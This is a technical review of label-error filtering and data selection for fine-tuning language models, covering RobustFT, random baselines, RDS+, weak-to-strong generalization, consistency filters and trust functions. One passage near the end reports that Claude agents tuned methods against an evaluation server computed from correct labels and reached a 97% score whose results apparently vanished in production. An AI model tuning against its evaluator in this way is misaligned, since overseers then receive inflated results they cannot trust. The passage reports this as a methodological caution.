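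Quality also depends on the task, so Mirza and colleagues use several scorers. A mathematical solution gets the score of its weakest step. For code, another model judges whether the program works and rewrites it, and more rewriting means a lower score. For writing, an answer that meets $m$ of $n$ stated constraints scores $m^2/n$. Meeting three of four constraints scores 2.25, while meeting the only constraint in a request scores 1. A partly faulty answer to a demanding request can outrank a faultless answer to a simple one, which may suit someone choosing useful examples but not someone looking for errors.

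When a dataset has no list of known errors, researchers usually judge these methods by selecting examples, fine-tuning a model on them and scoring it on a suite of benchmarks. Most of these studies test data selection in general, not only error removal, so a higher score may come from longer answers, more relevant topics or fewer near-duplicates.

Some selection methods tend to pick examples that resemble errors. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the perplexity of an answer given the request, divided by its perplexity without the request. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average token loss. If the request lowers the perplexity from 8 to 4, the IFD is 0.5. An answer pasted in from an unrelated request would have an IFD of about 1, because the request does not make it more predictable. Yet the method selects examples with high scores, on the theory that difficult examples teach more.

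### RobustFT: checking labels against the model's own answers

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUSTFT*, do set out to remove wrong answers. Their method has six steps:

1. The language model answers every training question directly.
2. It answers again, alternating between step-by-step reasoning and criticism of that reasoning.
3. A checker compares both answers with the given one. If they are consistent, the example counts as reliable, and otherwise as suspect.
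4. For each suspect question, the program puts a few similar reliable examples in the prompt, and the model answers a third time.
5. A reviewer, also a language model, combines the second and third answers into a new label.
6. The program keeps the half of the relabelled examples with the lowest "response entropy" and adds them to the reliable ones for fine-tuning.

The response entropy is the model's average token loss on its own third answer. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.16, and one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.80. The filter therefore ranks confident answers higher, whether or not they are right.

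The reference signal here is the model itself. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 65.3% of the questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. If it did equally well on the training questions, 30% of the labels were wrong and the checker required all three answers to agree, at most 46% of the examples would pass with a correct label. After the entropy filter, more than a third of the training set would be answers the model wrote.

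Luo and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the training answers in five datasets. The table gives test accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The SelfLabel baseline scores the same at every noise rate, so it apparently uses the model's own answers instead of the given ones.

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Ordinary, 30% wrong | Ordinary, 70% wrong | SelfLabel | RobustFT, 30% wrong | RobustFT, 70% wrong |
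|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.3 | 59.5 | 37.3 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.7 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 66.4 | 32.8 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| Drop (reading and numbers) | 87.2 | 85.3 | 66.4 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| FPB (tone of financial news) | 75.5 | 79.7 | 34.9 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 76.2 |

With 30% of the answers wrong, ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse on four of the five datasets, while RobustFT improved it on all five, by 2 to 9 points. However, SelfLabel beat RobustFT on FPB at noise rates of 50% and 70%. The paper gives RobustFT's score on FPB at the 70% rate as 76.2% in one table and 73.2% in another. The lower score would put it below the model without fine-tuning.

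RobustFT's accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.6 points when the share of correct labels dropped from 70% to 30%. This suggests that much of its gain comes from the model's own reasoning rather than from identifying and keeping correct labels. The paper reports no detection rates, which would help settle the question. It also doesn't include a model trained on clean answers for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels RobustFT recovered.

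Luo and colleagues describe their corruption only as "noise perturbation". The kind of error matters because a checker based on the model's answers will miss errors that the model tends to make. All five datasets have short answers that a program can check, although they present RobustFT as a method for open-ended text.

### Random subsets as the baseline

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) asked whether selection methods beat choosing examples at random. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples each. They tested more than 60 configurations, with three random subsets as the baseline.

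The comparison covered four methods. AlpaGasus uses GPT-3.5 to grade each example and keeps the highest-graded ones. Longest keeps the examples with the longest answers. Cherry ranks examples by instruction-following difficulty (IFD). DEITA grades examples with a trained scorer and skips any that are too similar to those already chosen.

On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, only DEITA beat random selection consistently. Its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the budget rose from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, a pool written by people, Cherry was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the team used 300 test prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about 6 points.

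How the selection methods ranked also depended on the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on the average of a wider set of tasks. The MMLU differences were small. At the smallest budget, accuracy ranged from 34.3% to 35.4% across 12 combinations of method and pool, and changing the training settings changed the accuracy of a single combination by up to 0.8 points. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the answer that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on any subset.

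The methods do find useful examples, though an ordinary random subset contains some of them too. Diddee and Ippolito also drew "strict random" subsets from the examples that no method had chosen, and these did worse than everything else in most tests.

Selection can also cost more than it saves. For the largest pool, the estimated cost of scoring was $427 with Cherry and $130 with DEITA, compared with $216 for training on everything. For Alpaca, a pool of 52,000 examples, scoring cost $111 with Cherry and $34 with DEITA, compared with $16 for training on everything.

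### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

These pools are small by the standards of deployed assistants. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million and tested the resulting models on seven tasks: MMLU, school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BBH), multilingual questions (TyDiQA), programming (HumanEval), reading comprehension (SQuAD) and AlpacaEval.

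Their best method, RDS+, needs a few query examples from each target task. It turns every text into a list of numbers by averaging the model's internal representations, with more weight on later tokens. It then cycles through the query examples, each time selecting the most similar example left in the pool.

The table gives average scores over the seven tasks for Llama 2 7B. Methods that use query examples select a separate dataset for each task in the first two columns and one dataset for all seven tasks in the third. "Balanced" random selection draws equally from each source in the pool. The two embedding methods work like RDS+ but use separate models to compare texts.

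| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 44.2 | – | – |
| Embeddings, NV | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings, GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
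| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Balanced random selection beat four of the seven other methods in the first column, three of six in the second and four of six in the third. The ranking of methods also depends on the pool. NV embeddings did slightly better than GTR embeddings with the small pool but almost 5 points worse with the large one.

Choosing the examples with the highest perplexity, the reverse of the small-loss rule, gave the lowest score in the first two columns. Wrong answers may be part of the reason, but these examples can also be unusual in format or topic.

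IFD's results depend heavily on which tasks are included. In the third setting, it scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, against 43.2 for balanced random selection, but only 17.0 on SQuAD, against 87.9. On average, it trails random selection by 11.8 points across all seven tasks, but by only 1.9 without SQuAD. SQuAD answers are scored by their overlap with a short reference answer, so the models may have lost points partly for wordiness.

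Most of RDS+'s lead over LESS in the small-pool comparison also comes from one task. RDS+ leads by 2.2 points on average, but by only about half a point without the programming task. On that task, RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. The task has 148 problems, and each of these scores comes from a single training run.

RDS+ has an advantage over random selection because its query examples come from the target tasks. When Ivison and colleagues used queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, the average was 50.4, close to the original result. But with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, Arena Hard queries averaged 67.3, far below the 74.7 of balanced random selection. Queries from the target tasks averaged 76.1.

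### Why random selection does well

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) offer an explanation for why random selection can do well. They ranked training examples by five measures of difficulty and fine-tuned two language models on the hardest ones. On three multiple-choice datasets, random selection was often the best method. They then grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how much each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full data's. Random subsets matched the full data best, and accuracy tended to be lower when the mismatch was larger (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). Subset size may explain part of this relationship, since larger subsets tend to match the full data better and also train better models.

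Random selection works less well when a few sources dominate the pool. On Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of task, Pandia and colleagues did better at small budgets by taking one example from each cluster. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) also reports a small gain over random selection, measured by loss on test data, even when the training and validation examples came from the same source.

### Two methods that swap places

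Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared IFD and DEITA when each method selected 10% of each pool. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rate and BBH accuracy in percent.

| Model | Pool | AlpacaEval, IFD | AlpacaEval, DEITA | BBH, IFD | BBH, DEITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 7.58 | 5.27 | 35.52 | 40.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WizardLM | 6.34 | 5.90 | 40.67 | 38.70 |
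| Mistral 7B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 6.50 | 5.92 | 33.68 | 33.70 |
| Mistral 7B | WizardLM | 5.84 | 5.09 | 36.55 | 37.18 |

In the first row, IFD wins on AlpacaEval and DEITA wins on BBH by more than 5 points. With the same model and a different pool, IFD wins on both. Adjusting the AlpacaEval win rate for answer length changes the winner in the last row, where DEITA then leads by 11.32 to 9.91. Han and Huang conclude that different selection criteria improve different abilities. Their table has no random baseline, so it can't show whether either method beats random selection.

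### When chance exceeds the gain

Many claimed improvements are small. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports relative gains of about 1% to 3% over the best earlier method. On an average score of 50, that is 0.5 to 1.5 points.

Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its score by more than the sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from testing on one particular set of questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times and changed only the seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put this variation at about twice the sampling error, so an error bar based only on the number of test questions leaves out the larger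 source of variation.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. In the low-scoring run, the model did not answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so some of the drop may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

In the same project, selecting the quarter of the examples with the best-structured reasoning led to a score of 69.5%. A random quarter led to 69.0%, and the full set to 69.5%. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of training runs per method needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ is about

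$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With $\sigma=4.4$, detecting a 3.2-point difference takes about 40 runs per method, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 400. With $\sigma=1$, detecting a 1-point difference still takes 21 runs per method.

Generating the answers adds further variation. At a decoding temperature of zero, a model always picks its most likely token, and at higher temperatures it draws tokens at random. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of their models with five seeds and measured the share of harmful requests it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, that share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share for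 Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral models, so temperature can change how models compare as well as add noise to the results.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make results repeatable. For *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, prompting strategy and task 30 times, with no training in between. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. They suggest that batching on the provider's servers may contribute to the variation, but they did not test this. On one question-answering task, the best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of paired runs, so a single comparison would pick the wrong one almost a quarter of the time. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, averaging three runs of each strategy would reduce that error rate to about 10%.

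The number of samples per question can reverse a ranking, as it did for the model trained on wrong answer keys. For programming problems, Ivison and colleagues report pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, at a temperature of 0.8. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt, A scores 50% and B scores 20%. With ten, A still scores 50%, but B scores 89%.

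Averaging several answers from one trained model reduces only the decoding variation. If training contributes a standard deviation of 4 points and decoding 2, testing one model ten times leaves the average score with a standard deviation of 4.0. Training three models and testing each once reduces it to 2.6.

### A minimum fair comparison

These findings suggest the following requirements for a study of a new selection method:

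1. It should include the model without fine-tuning and a model trained on all the data. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, note that earlier studies often omit the first of these, and that even the strongest methods sometimes fail to beat it. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates the value of the second: random subsets beat the full pool on reasoning tasks for two of three models, though by less than a point.
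2. It should draw at least three random subsets of the same size, both with and without balancing the sources. The choice between these two baselines was worth 3 points in the study by Ivison and colleagues, more than many claimed gains.
3. It should use at least two pools and several budgets, including the budget the user intends to use. Cherry's fall from first to last on Dolly happened between 5,000 and 10,000 examples.
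4. It should fix the task suite in advance and report every task separately. An average can hide a collapse like IFD's on SQuAD, and AlpacaEval alone would have made IFD look like a clear success.
5. It should train every method, including the baselines, with the same number of seeds. Three is a minimum for seeing whether the scores vary widely, and the formula above then gives the number needed for the claimed gain.
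6. It should use the same temperature and number of samples for every method and repeat the evaluation even at temperature zero, since *ReasonBENCH* found variation there too.
7. If it claims to remove errors, it should also report how many known errors the method found. RobustFT's scores alone can't separate error removal from the benefit of training on the model's own answers. Deliberate corruption, as in the GSM8K test of holdout-based weights, supplies known errors, but the study must say how it produced them.

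## Learning from a weaker model's labels

RobustFT takes its replacement labels from the model it is training, whereas in weak-to-strong training every label comes from a smaller, less capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves.

They fine-tuned a small model (the teacher) on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model (the student) on the teacher's labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

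$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{larger model with correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 70%, the student 78% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has closed 40% of the gap between the teacher and the copy. This share is called the performance gap recovered (PGR). On 22 text classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

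### Mistakes that a student can copy

A teacher's errors depend on the example, and it tends to make similar mistakes on similar questions, so a student can learn those mistakes along with the task.

Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters with simple classifiers for science questions. The teacher used only some of the student's input features, so the student could reproduce all of the teacher's answers, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping overall accuracy the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they wrote the teacher's answer into every prompt so that the student could easily copy it, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

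Without such help, larger students copied the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did, but the copying still did harm, sometimes within a single pass through the data. On the text tasks, using correct labels to decide when to stop training gave a PGR 10 points higher than using the teacher's labels. By contrast, when BERT's training data contained random errors, noisy validation labels had worked almost as well as clean ones.

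One remedy is an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students.

A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a student will learn from its labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors. Their theory covers students that learn linearly from the labels.

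### Filtering by consistency

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to remove the teacher's errors before training. The teacher answers each question ten times at a decoding temperature of 0.6, and its most common answer becomes the label. They keep a question in the training set only if that answer's share of the ten responses reaches a threshold.

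The table gives test accuracy in percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the easier GSM8K. The Llama 3 teacher has 8 billion parameters and its student has 70 billion. The DeepSeek teacher has 7 billion and its student has 67 billion.

| Training labels | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, MATH | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's, no filter | 27.2 | 16.8 | 75.2 | 62.4 |
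| Threshold 30% | 27.2 | 21.2 | 79.4 | 68.7 |
| Threshold 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 | 79.0 | 69.7 |
| Threshold 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 | 80.3 | 71.1 |
| Threshold 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 | 80.1 | 68.4 |
| Threshold 100% | 22.6 | – | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| Correct labels | 33.2 | 19.6 | 80.4 | 75.7 |

Label accuracy rises steadily with the threshold, but the remaining questions become fewer and easier. On MATH, which grades difficulty from 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. At a threshold of 100%, the Llama student scored below its teacher's 23.8%.

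Some of that drop may come from having less data, but leaving out harder questions can also lower accuracy. When Burns and colleagues used only correct labels and kept the number of examples constant, including harder examples generally improved accuracy.

Agreement is also least reliable on the questions a student most needs. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) measured this for Qwen3-4B voting on its own answers. On 91% of 29,434 problems, the model gave the same answer at least half the time, and that answer was correct on 87% of those problems. On the 9,218 problems where agreement was 75% or lower, these percentages were 72% and 69%.

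The second stage of the method by Shi and colleagues tries to bring the hard questions back:

1. The student trained in the first stage answers the discarded questions several times.
2. A second consistency filter keeps the questions on which its answers mostly agree.
3. A fresh copy of the larger model trains on both sets of questions.

The best results for Llama rose to 35.2% on MATH and 81.5% on GSM8K. With a first-stage threshold of 60% on GSM8K, adding the relabelled questions raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5% with the second filter, but lowered it to 78.8% without that filter.

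The second stage improved the Llama student with all 16 threshold combinations tested on GSM8K but only 4 of 15 on MATH, so the gain on MATH depends on choosing the thresholds well. The MATH result is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 121%, but the gap is only 9.4 points, and the student answered ten more of the 500 test questions correctly than it did when trained on correct labels.

### Predicting which labels are correct

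Consistency depends only on a teacher's answers. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses the teacher's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally for each token. A small neural network, the trust function, takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of the teacher's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It learns this from questions with known answers. The student then trains on the new questions whose labels have the highest estimated probabilities.

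The experiments cover three domains:

- For multiple-choice questions, the trust function learned from MMLU and scored labels for five other datasets.
- For mathematics, it usually learned from MATH and scored answers to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The students took AIME problems as their test.
- For chess, it learned from some puzzles and scored others from the same source.

The table gives the students' accuracy in percent. In each row, all the trained students had the same number of examples. "Teacher's confidence" selects the answers to which the teacher gave the highest probability.

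| Test | Teacher and student | Untrained | Random selection | Teacher's confidence | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
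| Chess | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Training on examples selected by the trust function worked nearly as well as training on correct labels in most rows, but fell 13 points short with OLMo2 on chess. The trust function beat random selection on AIME by only 0.6 points, and Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. The Llama result is more convincing because random selection left that student worse than it was before training.

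Other baselines included asking the teacher to state its confidence, keeping answers on which two teachers agreed, and ranking answers with a reward model. The trust function usually beat these too. One exception was a mathematics reward model with 72 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 23.3% on AIME when this model selected the answers, compared with 22.0% with the trust function.

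### Easier examples as well as fewer errors

Like the consistency filter, the trust function selects easy questions disproportionately often. On Omni-MATH, the easiest group of problems made up 12% of the pool but 57% of the examples selected from the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher's answers. Problems of difficulty 4 and above made up 67% of the pool but 12% of the selection.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess puzzles to separate this effect from the effect of label accuracy. One control group trained on randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered ones. Another trained on the filtered puzzles, with every label replaced by the dataset's own answer. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen3 students of four sizes.

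| Puzzles | Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Teacher's | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, same difficulty as filtered | Teacher's | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered | Teacher's | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered | Correct | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random | Correct | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points the smallest student gained from filtering, 2.7 of the 8.4 points the 4B student gained, and none of the larger students' gains. These figures may overstate the effect of difficulty, since a teacher is probably right more often on easy puzzles.

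Even for the 14B student, fewer label errors explain only part of the benefit of filtering. When both sets had correct labels, the student scored 43.6% with the filtered puzzles and 39.9% with random ones, so the choice of puzzles alone accounted for 3.7 points. The "correct" labels are also imperfect. About 5% of the teacher's labels on the filtered puzzles differed from the dataset's answer, but a chess engine often rated the teacher's move stronger.

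### Why combining two biased sources can fail

Another approach keeps all the questions and tries to improve the labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that two versions of this approach generally retain some error however much data they use.

In this theory, a model's output depends on a hidden "concept", such as the persona it adopts. The larger model can already produce the right output for each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions. The weaker model's labels reflect the right proportions, but its outputs are distorted.

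Suppose the right output is 10 under concept A and 0 under concept B, and the task always requires A. The larger model uses A 30% of the time and B otherwise, so its average output is 3. The weaker teacher always uses A but outputs 8. Fitting a mixture of the two gives a value between 3 and 8, so it can't reach 10. If the larger model's average were 12, some mixture would give 10, but finding the right weights would require already knowing that the answer is 10.

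Label refinement instead shows the teacher's labels to the larger model in a prompt and asks it for new ones. The refined labels use concept $k$ with probability

$$\hat q(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, k')$$

where $q(k' \mid x)$ is the proportion that the task requires and $P(k \mid x, k')$ is the probability that the model infers $k$ when the right concept is $k'$. If it recognises A 90% of the time, the average refined label is 9. This is better than 8, but the remaining error does not shrink with more questions.

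The proof assumes that the inputs have the same distribution before and after fine-tuning, that the larger model's output for a given concept stays the same, and that nobody observes the concepts or any correct labels for the task. Under these assumptions, Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that does recover the right answer. It estimates each concept separately, then takes the proportions from the teacher and the outputs from the larger model. In the example, 8 is closer to 10 than to 0, so the procedure identifies concept A and outputs 10. It works only if the teacher's distortions are small enough that this matching finds the right concept.

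*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable result under different assumptions. It shows that, in a simple kind of regression model, a student can improve with more data at the best possible rate even when its teacher's error does not shrink.

The negative result need not apply to a trust function, because a trust function uses information the theorem leaves out. On chess, it has correct labels from the task itself. On the other tasks, it assumes that hidden states indicate correctness in the same way on the new questions as on the old ones. This assumption can fail. A trust function trained on chess separated correct from wrong multiple-choice labels with an AUC of only 0.556.

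Transfer between multiple-choice datasets also varied. With the OLMo2 teacher, the AUC was above 0.99 on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, but 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA. Overlapping data may explain the near-perfect scores, because the roughly 100,000 auxiliary training questions distributed with MMLU include some from ARC and OpenBookQA. The SciQ and SocialIQA scores are therefore the safer guide to performance on a new dataset.

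### The labels that each filter needs

A consistency filter can score examples without any correct labels, but choosing its threshold requires some. The best first-stage threshold on MATH was 70% for Llama and 30% for DeepSeek. Using 70% for DeepSeek would have given 16.4%, slightly worse than no filter. The best published results use the thresholds that did best on the test questions, which a user could not know in advance.

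Trust functions need labelled examples before they can be used. On chess, the AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The chess teachers also needed 10,000 labelled puzzles to learn to write valid moves. Someone with 50,000 labelled puzzles could instead train the student on them directly. This worked much better than using a trust function for the larger OLMo2 students, but worse for most Qwen3 students. The multiple-choice baselines do not include a student trained directly on MMLU.

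The main experiments also used correct labels to decide how many examples to keep, except on chess, where the number was fixed. As an alternative, Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose a threshold using a small labelled sample from the new task. If a share $\hat r$ of the $n$ sampled labels above the threshold is wrong, the true share is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

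With 3,000 labelled puzzles and $\delta = 0.1$, the chosen threshold kept 16% of the data with an error rate below the 10% target. But the guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, and this one was the best of 3,000. After correcting for that choice, the lowest upper bound on the error rate was 15%, so no threshold was guaranteed to meet the target.

A user needs some correct labels to know whether a teacher helps. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the inputs, teacher labels and trained students are identical but the correct answers differ. The student does better than the teacher in one situation and worse in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can tell the two situations apart.

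A method can also depend on correct labels less visibly, through repeated tuning against scores computed from them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%, while a team of Claude agents reached 97%. The agents could use an evaluation server, and computing a PGR requires correct labels. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production".

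### When the teacher is confidently wrong

A consistency filter cannot catch a mistake that the teacher makes every time. Suppose the teacher gives the same wrong answer to one question 90% of the time and the correct answer to another 60% of the time. If the filter samples ten answers to each question and keeps a label when at least seven agree, it keeps the wrong label 99% of the time and the correct one only 38%.

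A second model can catch some of these errors. *SwS* (2025) kept a label only if it matched more than half of the teacher's answers and at least a quarter of the student's. Of the remaining labels, 97.5% were correct. A wrong label still passes if both models make the same error, just as it does when a reference model has learned the same mistake.

Hidden states can also correct confidence estimates based on how often a model gives an answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared answer frequency with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. On 13% of questions, the probe's confidence was much higher than the answer frequency. Answer frequency underestimated accuracy on those questions by 38 percentage points, while the probe's estimate was close. This is evidence that a probe can help keep correct labels that a consistency filter would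 discard, but it doesn't show that a probe can detect confident errors.

A trust function can learn to recognise confident errors if its training questions include enough of them, but it has no examples of the kinds of mistake that appear only in the new task. On SocialIQA, about a quarter of the labels it selected from the OLMo2 teacher were wrong.
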